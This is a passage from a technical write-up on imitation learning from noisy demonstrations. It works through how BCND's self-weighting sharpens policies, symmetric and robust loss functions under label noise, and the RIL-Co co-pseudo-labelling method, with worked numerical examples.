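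and q is the target distribution for the round, proportional to p·π_old. An error in state s now costs d(s)Z(s) instead of d(s). Štrupl and colleagues point out the corresponding effect in their method, where errors matter more in states that the agent visits often and that have a higher value.

In the second round, Z(s) is the sum of the squared action frequencies, which is the probability that two demonstrated actions chosen at random in that state are the same. It equals 1 where all demonstrators do the same thing, 0.52 in the 60/40 state, and 0.1 where ten actions are equally common. As the rounds continue, Z(s) approaches the share of the most common action, so a state with ten equally common actions keeps a tenth of the influence of one where all demonstrators act alike.

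Repeated reweighting reduces the influence of states where demonstrators disagree, which can help or hurt. Demonstrators may try many different actions after a bad slip, and a network probably loses little by fitting those states less closely. But they also disagree at junctions where several routes are good, or at the hardest moment of a task, and those states lose influence too. States where everyone makes the same mistake keep their full influence.

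For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral over densities. Take two states with equal amounts of data, in which the demonstrated actions have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose the policy has the correct centre in both states but, as in BCND, a single width for all states. BC would set that width to 0.36. In the next round, the state with the more consistent actions would have 1.65 times the influence of the other. With six such action dimensions, the ratio would be 20. BCND's learning-rate factor cannot correct the imbalance, because it is one number for the whole round.

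### Peak height matters more than share

The power rule also holds for densities, but then the dominant mode is the highest peak, and a peak can be high because it is narrow. Consider a mixture of well-separated Gaussian peaks, where peak i contains a share wᵢ of the data and has a standard deviation σᵢ. Integrating pᵐ over each peak shows that after m rounds its probability is proportional to

wᵢᵐ / σᵢᵐ⁻¹

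Suppose experts supply 60% of the actions in a state, centred at +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 40% are bad actions centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density peaks at 0.48 for the expert actions and 1.60 for the bad ones, so each round multiplies the odds of a bad action by 3.3. The probability of a bad action rises from 40% to 69% in the second round, 88% in the third, 96% in the fourth and 98.8% in the fifth, which leaves only 1.2% for the expert actions, although they were the majority of the data.

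With these widths, the two peaks are equally high when the bad cluster contains one sixth of the data. Above that share, the flexible policy converges to the bad action. This threshold is much lower when actions have more dimensions. If the bad cluster is five times narrower in each of six dimensions, its peak is higher once it contains more than about one action in 15,600.

The height of a density also depends on the scale on which the designer records an action. Multiplying all actions by a constant changes the height of both peaks by the same factor. A nonlinear change, such as recording the logarithm of a force, stretches some parts of the range more than others and can reverse which peak is higher. BCND with a flexible policy could then learn a different behaviour from the same demonstrations.

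### A single Gaussian can pick the other peak

BCND's own networks output one Gaussian each, and this changes the result. In the example, BC centres a single Gaussian at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1.06. Such a wide curve is nearly flat across either cluster. What matters for the weights is then mostly how far each cluster is from the centre, and the expert's cluster is closer because it has more of the data. The table follows the expert's share of the weighted data for the two kinds of policy:

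| Round | Expert's share, flexible policy | Expert's share, single Gaussian | Centre of the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 31% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 12% | 71% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 4% | 75% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1% | 79% | 0.46 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 0.93 |

The same data and weighting rule lead the two policies to opposite behaviours. Repeating the calculation with other cluster sizes shows that the single Gaussian also ends at the bad action once the narrow, bad cluster contains about 44% of the data, compared with 17% for the flexible policy.

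The Gaussian also moves slowly. After five rounds its centre is at 0.46, about one standard deviation short of the experts' centre at +1. Sasaki and Yamashina run their own toy example, in which 40% of the actions are bad, for 15 rounds, three times as many as in their experiments.

Under own-likelihood weighting, more expressive policies would move the outcome towards the power rule, and hence towards narrow clusters of errors, even though greater expressiveness usually helps in imitation learning. Chen and colleagues, for instance, mention diffusion policies, which can capture several modes that BC struggles to model.

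### How close BCND is to mean shift

Sasaki and Yamashina call their procedure analogous to mean shift, and for a single Gaussian the resemblance is very close. Carreira-Perpiñán (2015), in *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering*, gives the update for a Gaussian kernel. It replaces a point μ with a local average of the data points aₙ:

μ_new = Σₙ aₙ N(aₙ; μ, σ²) / Σₙ N(aₙ; μ, σ²)

Here N is the Gaussian density, and σ is a bandwidth the user chooses. BCND weights the demonstrations by the old policy's density, and the Gaussian with the highest weighted likelihood is centred on the weighted mean. So within one state, each round after the first moves the centre by exactly one mean-shift step, with the old policy's width as the bandwidth. BCND refits the width every round, whereas standard mean shift keeps the bandwidth fixed.

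The two policies in the example disagree because of the bandwidth. Mean shift climbs a smoothed version of the data, in which each point is spread into a Gaussian of bandwidth σ. Smoothing lowers a narrow peak much more than a wide one, so the bad peak, which is narrower, is higher than the expert's at bandwidths below 0.43 and lower at bandwidths above it. The Gaussian policy starts with a bandwidth of 1.06, at which the peaks blur into one hill with its top on the expert's side. Its bandwidth falls below 0.43 only in the tenth round, when its centre has already reached 0.93. A flexible policy does no smoothing, so the narrow peak keeps its full height from the beginning.

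Carreira-Perpiñán also reports that with a Gaussian kernel and a fixed bandwidth, no mean shift step lowers the smoothed density, and the point converges to a peak from nearly any start. That peak is near the starting point and may not be the highest. Mean shift clustering algorithms find many peaks because they start a search from every data point, while BCND starts one search per state, from the average of the demonstrated actions.

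Sasaki and Yamashina cite a 1975 paper by Fukunaga and Hostetler for mean shift. According to Carreira-Perpiñán, that paper derived a "blurring" version, in which the data points move at every step. With a Gaussian kernel, blurring eventually collapses the dataset to a single point at any bandwidth. BCND reweights the original demonstrations each time, so the version of mean shift that leaves the data in place is the better comparison.

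One weakness of mean shift may also affect BCND on robots with many motors. Carreira-Perpiñán writes that in high dimensions, a tiny decrease in bandwidth can abruptly change the number of peaks from one to many. As a BCND policy narrows, it could therefore switch quickly from following the overall average to settling on a small local cluster of actions.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Sasaki and Yamashina's second explanation is less convincing. They attribute the movement towards the expert to "mode seeking properties" of the forward KL divergence. The KL divergence has two directions:

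forward: KL(p‖π) = Σₐ p(a|s) log [ p(a|s) / π(a|s) ]

reverse: KL(π‖p) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / p(a|s) ]

BC minimises the forward divergence. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, explains how the forward and reverse divergences penalise a policy differently. The forward divergence goes to infinity if the policy's probability goes to zero for anything in the data, which forces the policy to cover all of it. In the reverse divergence, an option the policy never takes contributes nothing, so the policy can concentrate on one mode and ignore the rest.

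Sasaki and Yamashina cite *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* for their claim, but in that paper Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) write the opposite, that the forward divergence leads to mode-covering behaviour and the reverse to mode-seeking behaviour. They suggest that mode seeking could be one reason adversarial imitation outperforms BC when data is scarce. After testing this, they conclude that most of the advantage comes instead from matching the states the expert visits.

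Ke, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, agree about the directions and show how mode covering can fail. In one of their examples, demonstrators avoid a tree by turning left or right equally often, and a Gaussian policy of fixed width fitted by BC drives into the tree. They also trained policies on a task with three actions, where the demonstrator used two actions equally often and never used the third. Minimising the forward divergence gave each demonstrated action 39% and the unused one 22%. Minimising the reverse divergence gave 77% to one demonstrated action, but the unused one still got 17%.

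The distinction disappears when the policy is flexible enough to represent p, because both divergences are then smallest at π = p and neither favors the dominant mode. Ke and colleagues accordingly discuss the choice of divergence for policies that cannot match the data exactly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, similarly warns that the usual intuition about covering and seeking modes assumes a policy with a single mode.

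So the sharpening in BCND must come from the reweighting. Every round minimises a forward divergence, but to a new target that is more concentrated than the last. The policy therefore fits the original demonstrations steadily worse. In the 60/40 state, KL(p‖π) is 0 after the first round, 0.02 after the second and 0.26 after the fifth. *TMPO* uses a standard inequality to show that a forward divergence below δ keeps every probability within √(δ/2) of its target. A policy that stayed below 0.02 would have to choose A between 50% and 70% of the time, so it could not reach the 88% that five rounds produce.

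The procedure as a whole seeks modes, and its result also solves a problem with a *reverse* divergence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly maximises a reward minus a penalty β KL(π‖π_ref) for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref multiplied by the exponential of reward/β. If the reference is p, the reward is log p(a|s) and β = 1/(m − 1), this policy is proportional to pᵐ, which is what m rounds of BCND give.

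Sasaki and Yamashina's argument requires only that the first policy be closer to the expert's mode than to the bad one. When a single Gaussian is fit to two clusters, this is true whenever experts are in the majority, because the mean is closer to the larger cluster.

### Random errors and repeated errors

*A Survey of Imitation Learning (2023)* states that BCND converges to the optimal policy only when optimal demonstrations are the majority. With two discrete actions, the power rule gives the same condition for each state. With more actions, a majority is not necessary. If 30% of the actions in a state are the expert's and ten different errors account for 7% each, the expert's action reaches a probability of 99.3% by the fifth round. With continuous actions, a majority is not sufficient either, as the narrow cluster example showed. Even when experts supply a large majority of the demonstrations,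 reweighting can converge to an error if the experts split their choices among several good actions.

Uniformly random errors are therefore easy to remove. Suppose a demonstrator picks one of ten actions at random 80% of the time and the correct one otherwise. The correct action makes up 28% of the data and each of the others 8%, so five rounds of reweighting raise the correct action's share to 98%. With enough data, the correct action remains the most common at any error rate below 100%. Zhang and colleagues prove the related result that a model sampled at low temperature can outperform a single expert who makes mistakes uniformly at random. If the demonstrator always made the same mistake, reweighting would favor that mistake over the correct action once the error rate passed 50%.

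Continuous actions make the repeated mistake more dangerous. Identical actions form an infinitely narrow peak, so a perfectly flexible policy would converge to the mistake in the second round, however rare it was. A single Gaussian smooths the spike, but may still follow it. Suppose the expert's actions are centred at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 30% of the recorded actions are errors. The errors are either uniformly random between −1 and 1 or always exactly zero. As in the earlier torque example, BC puts the centre at 0.56 in either case. Later rounds move the two policies in opposite directions:

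| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre with uniformly random errors | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Centre with errors of exactly zero | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Random errors are spread thinly, and those far from the centre lose their weight. The zeros are all close enough to the centre of the first Gaussian to keep some weight, and as the policy narrows, their total weight grows relative to that of the expert's scattered actions. This is consistent with Sasaki and Yamashina's weaker results for a constant zero action. The outcome depends on the expert's precision. If the expert's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expert's actions would form the stronger peak, and the second round would move the centre from 0.56 to 0.67 despite the zeros.

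## Symmetric losses and the likelihood weight

BCND computes its weights once per round and then trains an ensemble on them. If the weights are recomputed from the current policy at every gradient step, own-likelihood weighting is gradient descent on a simple loss. For discrete actions that loss is symmetric, so a theorem about classification with wrong labels applies.

### From the weight to the loss

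The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π/π. Multiplying both sides by π,

π_θ(a|s) ∇ log π_θ(a|s) = ∇ π_θ(a|s)

The left side is the BC gradient for one demonstrated action, weighted by the current probability of that action. The right side is the gradient of the probability itself. Following it upwards is the same as gradient descent on the loss

L(s,a) = 1 − π_θ(a|s)

The probabilities of the |A| possible actions add up to 1, so the values of this loss over all actions add up to |A| − 1 for any policy. A loss with such a constant sum is called symmetric. The BC loss, −log π, is not symmetric, and it grows without limit as the probability of a demonstrated action goes to zero. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* also uses a symmetric loss, but for a discriminator with two labels, not for the actions.

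The implementation must treat the weight as a constant within each gradient step. If automatic differentiation also passes through the weight, the gradient of π log π is (1 + log π)∇π, which changes sign at π = 1/e. Training would then lower the probability of every demonstrated action that starts below about 37%.

### Frozen and moving weights

A round of BCND and a run with moving weights pursue the same goal at different speeds. Since log x is never more than x − 1,

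π_new − π_old ≥ π_old log(π_new/π_old)

The right side, averaged over the demonstrations, is the improvement in the weighted log-likelihood that BCND maximises. So whenever a round improves on the old policy's weighted log-likelihood, the average probability of the demonstrated actions rises by at least as much. This holds for neural networks that share parameters across states, as well as for the fully flexible policy assumed in the power rule.

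In the 60/40 state, the average probability of a demonstrated action is 0.52 after plain BC and 0.58 after five rounds of BCND. It can't exceed 0.60, the value for a policy that always chooses A. Frozen weights hold the policy at a known intermediate point until the round ends. With moving weights, the policy keeps drifting towards the most frequent action until training ends, and how far it gets depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

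Moving weights need only one training run, which matters for large models. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a method for language models, applies them to every token. But moving weights don't protect against memorised actions, whereas BCND's disjoint split does.

### Why uniform noise does no harm

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proves that a symmetric loss tolerates a high rate of uniform noise. For demonstrations, let ν be the probability that a recorded action is wrong, and suppose all |A| − 1 wrong actions are equally likely. Let R be a policy's average loss on the correct actions and R_ν its average loss on the recorded ones.

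The proof takes two lines. A recorded action is correct with probability 1 − ν and contributes R. Otherwise it is one of the wrong actions, whose losses add up to C − R on average, where C is the constant sum:

R_ν = (1 − ν) R + [ν/(|A| − 1)] (C − R)

R_ν = νC/(|A| − 1) + [1 − ν|A|/(|A| − 1)] R

The first term in the last line is the same for every policy. The factor in front of R is positive as long as

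ν < (|A| − 1)/|A|

Below that limit, the policy with the lowest loss on the noisy data also has the lowest loss on clean data. With four actions, the limit is 75%. At a noise rate of 60%, the correct action makes up 40% of the data and each wrong action 20%, and R_ν = 0.6 + 0.2R. Above 75%, the factor multiplying R is negative, and training would favor the worst policy.

A demonstrator who picks a uniformly random action with probability ε sometimes picks the correct one by chance, so the noise rate is only ε(|A| − 1)/|A|. The theorem therefore covers any ε below 1.

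The result holds for any set of policies, including networks too small to fit every state. With unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, the most probable action is the same as under BC, as it was for BCND.

High noise rates are also more harmful when data is limited. At 60% noise, a difference between two policies is only a fifth as large on the noisy data as on clean data, so sampling error can hide it more easily. The bound that Ghosh and colleagues prove for finite datasets therefore allows five times as much excess error as without noise, and 75 times as much at 74% noise.

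The theorem assumes that noise changes the recorded actions but not the states. This fits one of the imitation settings that Yu and colleagues study, in which amateurs label existing images with driving commands. If demonstrators instead make mistakes while in control, those mistakes affect later states. The theorem then still applies to the choice of action in the recorded states, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the return.

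Ghosh and colleagues ran their experiments with mean absolute error, which is 2 − 2π for a network that outputs probabilities, or twice the loss above. With 60% of the training labels wrong, a network trained with this loss classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 59% for one trained with cross-entropy, as the BC loss is called in classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 53% and 31%.

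### Uneven noise and the dominant mode

Real mistakes are rarely uniform. Ghosh and colleagues prove two further results for non-uniform noise, but both also require some policy in the chosen set to have zero loss on clean data. For the loss 1 − π, this means that the skilled demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state and that the network can reproduce all of these choices.

In the first result, the noise rate varies between states, but the wrong actions remain equally likely. The loss still tolerates the noise if the rate is below (|A| − 1)/|A| in every state and the best achievable clean loss is zero. The second condition matters because noise reduces a state's weight in the loss. With four actions, a state with 60% noise counts a fifth as much as a clean one, and a network that can't fit both will fit the clean one at the expense of the noisy one. If the best achievable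 clean loss is ρ rather than zero, the bound on the learned policy's clean loss is ρ divided by the smallest weight of any state. If that weight is a fifth, a ρ of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.25.

The second result allows some wrong actions to be more likely than others. It requires diagonal dominance, which means that demonstrators take each correct action more often than they replace it with any *particular* wrong one. It also assumes that the noise depends on the state only through which action is correct.

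For a flexible policy, one can see directly why this condition is needed. The average loss in state s is

1 − Σₐ p_D(a|s) π(a|s)

This expression is linear in π, so it is minimized by putting all the probability on the action with the largest p_D(a|s). The policy therefore recovers the skilled action if and only if that action is the dominant mode, regardless of how the noise arose. In classification, this dominant-mode assumption is called diagonal dominance.

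Two states with the same noise rate can therefore have opposite outcomes. Suppose the correct action makes up 40% of the data in both. If the three wrong actions make up 30%, 20% and 10% in the first state, the policy converges to the correct action there. If they make up 45%, 10% and 5% in the second, it converges to the most common mistake, even though 60% noise is below the 75% limit for uniform errors.

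*L_DMI* (2019) offers a loss that tolerates any pattern and amount of noise, provided the noise does not depend on the individual example. The loss relies on the determinant of a matrix that tabulates predictions against recorded labels. Swapping two predicted classes leaves the determinant's absolute value unchanged, so something other than the loss has to establish which class is which.

### A mixed policy becomes a fixed one

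Noise tolerance only means that noise does not move the minimum of the loss. Even on perfect data, a learner minimizes 1 − π by always taking the expert's most frequent action in each state, rather than by matching the expert's policy. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left 55% of the time and on the right otherwise, the learner always passes on the left. That is harmless if both routes are good. But in rock-paper-scissors, where an expert plays each move a third of the time, the learner always plays whichever move appears slightly more often in the data, so it is easy to beat.

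An appendix by Ghosh and colleagues gives a different minimum for mean absolute error, at the point where the predicted probabilities equal the label frequencies. That point minimizes the distance between the prediction and the vector of frequencies, but training averages the loss over individual labels, and that average is linear in the predicted probabilities. Their conclusion that the loss identifies the most likely label holds in either case.

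### A weight between the two extremes

*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) found that mean absolute error, a symmetric loss, can be very slow to train. On clean CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven passes.

The cause is the small weights. Suppose a policy gives A a probability of only 1% in the 60/40 state. With small gradient steps of equal size on the network's raw scores, raising A to 50% takes about 44 times as many steps with moving weights as with BC. Adam, the optimiser Zhang and Sabuncu also used here, does not remove differences in weight between examples. A label at 50% has fifty times the weight of one still at 1%, so the network mostly refines what it has already learned.

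Their compromise, generalised cross-entropy, has an exponent q between 0 and 1:

L_q(s,a) = [1 − π_θ(a|s)^q] / q

The gradient of the generalized cross-entropy loss, (1 − π^q)/q, is the behavioral cloning (BC) gradient multiplied by π^q. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes the BC loss, and at q = 1 it is 1 − π. A fifty-fold difference in weight at q = 1 shrinks to about fifteen-fold at q = 0.7.

For a flexible policy, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives a policy proportional to p_D raised to the power 1/(1 − q). The exponent thus has the same effect as a number of BCND rounds, as the 60/40 state shows:

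| q | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent BCND rounds | 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| Probability of A | 60% | 69% | 79% | 88% | 98% | 100% |

BCND could use the same exponent. If each round weighted the data by π_old^q, the power of p_D would grow as 1 + q + q² + … and converge to 1/(1 − q), so more rounds would no longer sharpen the policy without limit.

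A smaller q weakens the guarantee. Zhang and Sabuncu derive a bound on how far the learned classifier's loss on clean labels can exceed the lowest possible loss. With ten classes, q = 0.7 and 40% uniform noise, the bound is 0.11, for a loss that ranges from 0 to 1.43. At 80% noise, the bound is 1.14, which rules out very little.

They also tested a truncated version, which ignores any example whose label has a predicted probability of 0.5 or less. It combines both kinds of weight, because π^q changes at every step while the decision to keep or drop an example is fixed for ten passes through the data. To avoid dropping nearly everything at the start, they first trained on the full dataset for 40 or 80 passes. In imitation learning, a threshold of 0.5 could remove all the data from a state where experts split their choices among three good actions.

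The table gives their test accuracies with 40% noise and q = 0.7. For "similar classes", they changed labels in some classes to one particular other class, such as trucks to cars, or cats to dogs and vice versa. For "next class", they changed labels in every class to the next class in the list.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, similar classes | CIFAR-100, next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
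| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 48.2% | 80.1% | 42.7% |
| Mean absolute error | 67.0% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 8.2% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.1% | 61.8% | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Truncated version | 87.6% | 62.6% | 82.3% | 47.7% |

Mean absolute error did worst in every column, although the correct label was always the most common one. The theorem is about the minimum of the loss, which these networks did not get near.

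Cross-entropy did much better here than in the 2017 experiments, partly because Zhang and Sabuncu report accuracy from when validation accuracy peaked, before the network had memorised many wrong labels. In another test on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, they trained a smaller network for 100 passes and measured accuracy at the end. Mean absolute error reached 74.3%, generalised cross-entropy 64.8% and cross-entropy 62.4%. The intermediate exponent in generalised cross-entropy seems to delay memorisation more than it prevents it.

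The third column most closely resembles a habit shared by many non-experts, and generalised cross-entropy did worse than cross-entropy there. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that when the confused classes look alike, the network becomes confident in wrong labels, which then receive a high weight. Testing with uniform noise makes a weight based on the learner's own confidence look better than it is.

### Continuous actions

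For continuous actions such as motor torques and steering angles, π is a density, and the loss 1 − π has no lower limit. If a Gaussian policy is centred on a single demonstrated action and becomes ever narrower, its density at that action goes to infinity, and so does its average density over the dataset, however bad the action is. Even with unlimited clean data, BCND's policy becomes too narrow. If the expert's actions follow a Gaussian with standard deviation s, the policy has a standard deviation of s/√m after m rounds, or 0.45s after five.

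Statisticians met this problem well before BCND. Basu, Harris and colleagues (1998), in *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*, proposed a loss with a correction. In the notation used here, with β > 0 as the exponent of the weight, the policy minimises

∫ π(a|s)^(1+β) da − (1 + 1/β) E_D[ π(a|s)^β ]

The second term rewards density at the demonstrated actions. The first penalises narrow policies, whose densities are high. Setting the gradient to zero gives the condition stated in *Density Power Downweighting and Robust Inference* (2019):

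E_D[ π^β ∇log π ] = ∫ π^(1+β) ∇log π da

The left side is own-likelihood weighting with exponent β. The right side is the value the left side would have if the data came from the policy itself. Subtracting the right side removes the narrowing that the weights cause on clean data. As β approaches 0, the condition becomes the maximum-likelihood condition, which is also the condition for BC.

Windham proposed a related correction in 1995. It also weights the data by a power of the fitted density, then adjusts the fit for the shrinkage that the weights would cause in clean data. For a Gaussian, this means multiplying the variance by 1 + β after each weighted fit, so with BCND's weights the designer would double the variance every round. In *A comparison of related density-based minimum divergence estimators* (2000), Jones, Hjort and colleagues showed that Windham's method also minimises a divergence,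 and found that it performs much like the method of Basu and colleagues.

Both methods resist scattered outliers. In BC, an action pulls the centre of a Gaussian in proportion to its distance from that centre, whereas with β = 1 the pull is strongest at one standard deviation and 18 times weaker at three. *Robust and efficient estimation of nonparametric generalized linear models* (2022) notes that any β above zero limits the influence of a single observation, which protects the estimate against small amounts of contamination.

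Windham's correction can fail when the bad actions form a large cluster. In the earlier example, expert actions lie around +1 (standard deviation 0.5) and bad actions around −1 (standard deviation 0.1). If 10% of the actions are bad, applying the correction with β = 1, starting from the BC policy, moves the policy's centre from 0.8 to 1.0, and the bad cluster has almost no influence. If 40% are bad, the centre only moves from 0.20 to 0.24 and the standard deviation grows to 1.40, so the policy covers both clusters and is centred where few demonstrators acted. The uncorrected rule reached the expert's cluster in the 40% case because the policy narrowed until it could cover only one cluster.

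The density power correction can fail when actions repeat exactly. For a one-dimensional Gaussian and β = 1, the corrected loss again has no lower limit once more than about 35% of the actions in a state are identical. With six action dimensions, the threshold falls to about 6%.

These corrections also depend on the policy being too simple to represent the outliers. The density power divergence is zero only when the policy equals the data distribution, so a fully flexible policy trained with it copies the mixture of good and bad actions, just as BC does. The penalty that keeps the loss bounded also removes the preference for the dominant mode. The same is true for discrete actions, where the corrected loss with β = 1 is squared error. Ghosh and colleagues also tested squared error and describe its robustness as between that of cross-entropy and mean absolute error.

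## Robust adversarial imitation with two classifiers

A symmetric loss can also protect the discriminator in adversarial imitation, which has only two labels. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, AISTATS 2021) builds on this idea with RIL-Co (Robust Imitation Learning with Co-pseudo-labeling), a method that needs no quality labels. In RIL-Co, two classifiers label data for each other, and the score of one becomes the policy's reward. The method does not weight actions by the policy's own likelihood.

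### What the classifier compares

GAIL's learner stops improving once it reproduces the demonstrators' mixture of good and bad behaviour, because the discriminator then has no difference left to detect. RIL-Co therefore adds non-expert pairs to the learner's side of the comparison:

ρ_C = λ ρ_N + (1 − λ) ρ_π

Here ρ_π is the distribution of state-action pairs that the learner's policy π produces, and λ is the fraction of non-expert pairs in the comparison distribution ρ_C. Suppose experts supply 60% of the demonstrations, λ is 0.5 and the learner has become a perfect expert. Expert pairs then make up 50% of the comparison pairs but 60% of the demonstrations, so a classifier can still learn to score expert pairs higher.

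A classifier g gives each pair x = (s,a) a score, positive for "expert" and negative for "non-expert". Its balanced risk on two distributions P and Q is

R(g; P, Q) = ½ E_P[ ℓ(g(x)) ] + ½ E_Q[ ℓ(−g(x)) ]

The loss ℓ(z) falls as z rises, so the risk is low when pairs from P have high scores and pairs from Q have low ones. P and Q each get half of the weight, however many samples there are of each. RIL-Co solves

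max over π, min over g:  R(g; ρ′, ρ_C)

The classifier learns to separate the demonstrations from the comparison pairs, while the policy learns to produce pairs with high scores.

### Symmetric losses for two labels

With two labels, a loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant c for every score z. The logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which GAIL uses, is not symmetric, since this sum is 1.39 at z = 0 and 2.25 at z = 2. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eᶻ) is symmetric with c = 1. It is the two-label case of the loss 1 − π over actions.

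Dividing a loss by ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) makes it symmetric. Tangkaratt and colleagues used the active-passive loss, which averages the logistic loss, normalised in this way, and the sigmoid loss:

ℓ_AP(z) = ½ · log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) / [ log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + log(1 + eᶻ) ] + ½ · 1/(1 + eᶻ)

The combined loss is 0.09 at z = 2, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.91 at z = −2. The theory behind RIL-Co holds for any symmetric loss. RIL-Co uses this combination because earlier research on noisy labels had found that it underfits less than either part alone. Underfitting was also the weakness of mean absolute error in Zhang and Sabuncu's image experiments.

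### When the unlabelled comparison gives the right classifier

Minimising R(g; ρ′, ρ_C) is useful only if it gives the same classifier as minimising R(g; ρ_E, ρ_N), the risk with correct labels. Lemma 1 of the paper shows when this is so. It assumes that the learner's behaviour is itself a mixture, with an expert fraction κ:

ρ_π = κ ρ_E + (1 − κ) ρ_N

Tangkaratt and colleagues make this assumption because κ usually starts near 0, when the randomly initialised policy behaves much like the non-experts, and rises towards 1 as the policy improves.

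Under this assumption, experts account for a fraction β = κ(1 − λ) of the comparison pairs. Let e be the average loss on expert pairs with the label "expert", and n the average loss on non-expert pairs with the label "non-expert". Because the loss is symmetric, the average losses with the wrong labels are c − e and c − n. Adding up the four combinations gives

2R(g; ρ′, ρ_C) = αe + (1 − α)(c − n) + β(c − e) + (1 − β)n

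2R(g; ρ′, ρ_C) = (α − β)(e + n) + (1 − α + β)c

Since e + n is twice R(g; ρ_E, ρ_N), this is the lemma:

R(g; ρ′, ρ_C) = [α − κ(1 − λ)] R(g; ρ_E, ρ_N) + ½ [1 − α + κ(1 − λ)] c

The last term is the same for every classifier, so as long as the factor α − κ(1 − λ) is positive, the best classifier for the unlabelled data is also the best one for telling experts from non-experts. With α = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the factor falls from 0.6 for an untrained learner to 0.1 for a perfect one, so sampling error matters more as the learner improves.

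### From the classifier to the expert's policy

The policy's reward for a pair is ℓ(−g(x)), which is high when the pair's score is high. Its average reward is

κ(c − e) + (1 − κ)n = n + κ(c − e − n)

The last bracket equals c − 2R(g; ρ_E, ρ_N). A classifier that scores all pairs the same has a risk of c/2, so the bracket is positive for any classifier with a lower risk. The policy's reward is then highest at κ = 1. This is Theorem 1, which states that, given the optimal classifier, the policy with the highest reward is the expert's.

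The argument relies heavily on the mixture assumption, which leaves κ as the only thing the policy can change. A real policy could also repeat a few high-scoring pairs and neglect the rest of the task. Pan and colleagues discuss this problem for their own method, which also rewards the policy with a learned score, and prove that it recovers the optimal policy only under an extra condition that rules out such concentration.

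The lemma also shows how far the learner can get before the factor reaches zero. The limit is κ = α/(1 − λ), or 1 if that is smaller:

| Expert share α | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

With λ = 0, RIL-Co becomes a version of GAIL and the limit is the expert share, so a symmetric loss alone is not enough. Tangkaratt and colleagues assume that α is above 0.5, so any λ of at least 0.5 keeps the factor positive throughout training. They chose 0.5, the smallest such value, because a larger λ gives more influence to data with guessed labels.

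### The algorithm

The labels are guesses because nobody has a separate sample of non-expert behaviour. RIL-Co takes its non-expert pairs from the demonstrations by pseudo-labelling, which means treating a model's own predictions as training labels. A single classifier that learns from its own labels can become overconfident in its mistakes. Tangkaratt and colleagues therefore combine pseudo-labelling with co-training, an older technique in which two models supply labels for each other, and call the result co-pseudo-labeling. The algorithm works as follows:

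1. Split the demonstrations into two disjoint parts, D₁ and D₂, and initialise a policy and two classifiers, g₁ and g₂.
2. Run the current policy for 640 steps in total, spread over 32 parallel simulations, and store the resulting pairs.
3. Draw 640 pairs from D₂ and score them with g₂. Among those with negative scores, take the 128 lowest as non-expert examples for g₁. Use g₁ in the same way to pick examples from D₁ for g₂.
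4. Train g₁ to give high scores to D₁ and low scores to its non-expert examples and the policy's pairs. Train g₂ likewise with D₂. With λ = 0.5, the demonstrations have half of the weight, and the non-expert examples and the policy's pairs have a quarter each.
5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning with the reward ℓ(−g₁(x)).
6. Repeat from step 2. After training, only the policy is kept.

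Picking the lowest scores favours pairs that a classifier labels confidently. Each classifier trains on demonstrations that the other has not used as positive examples, so a pair that one has memorised does not automatically keep its label. This protects less against shared errors, because both classifiers can misjudge a behaviour in the same way if it is common in both halves of the data.

### Where the expert majority matters

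The lemma does not strictly need an expert majority. With α = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the factor stays positive until κ reaches 0.8, and any λ above 0.6 keeps it positive up to κ = 1. However, the lemma assumes access to true non-expert pairs, which the algorithm does not have. The consequences below follow from the lemma's algebra, but Tangkaratt and colleagues do not claim them.

Let η be the fraction of the supposed non-expert examples that really come from the expert. The factor then becomes

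α − λη − (1 − λ)κ

If the pseudo-labels are no better than random draws from the demonstrations, η equals α and the factor is (1 − λ)(α − κ). It reaches zero at κ = α, as in GAIL, so the extra data does not help. With α = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the learner can become a perfect expert only if fewer than 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. With α = 0.55, the limit is 10%.

A negative factor is worse than a weak one. The classifier with the lowest risk then gives high scores to non-experts and low scores to experts, so the policy's reward favors non-expert behaviour. The pseudo-labels are reversed too, which means that η rises to 1 and the factor becomes

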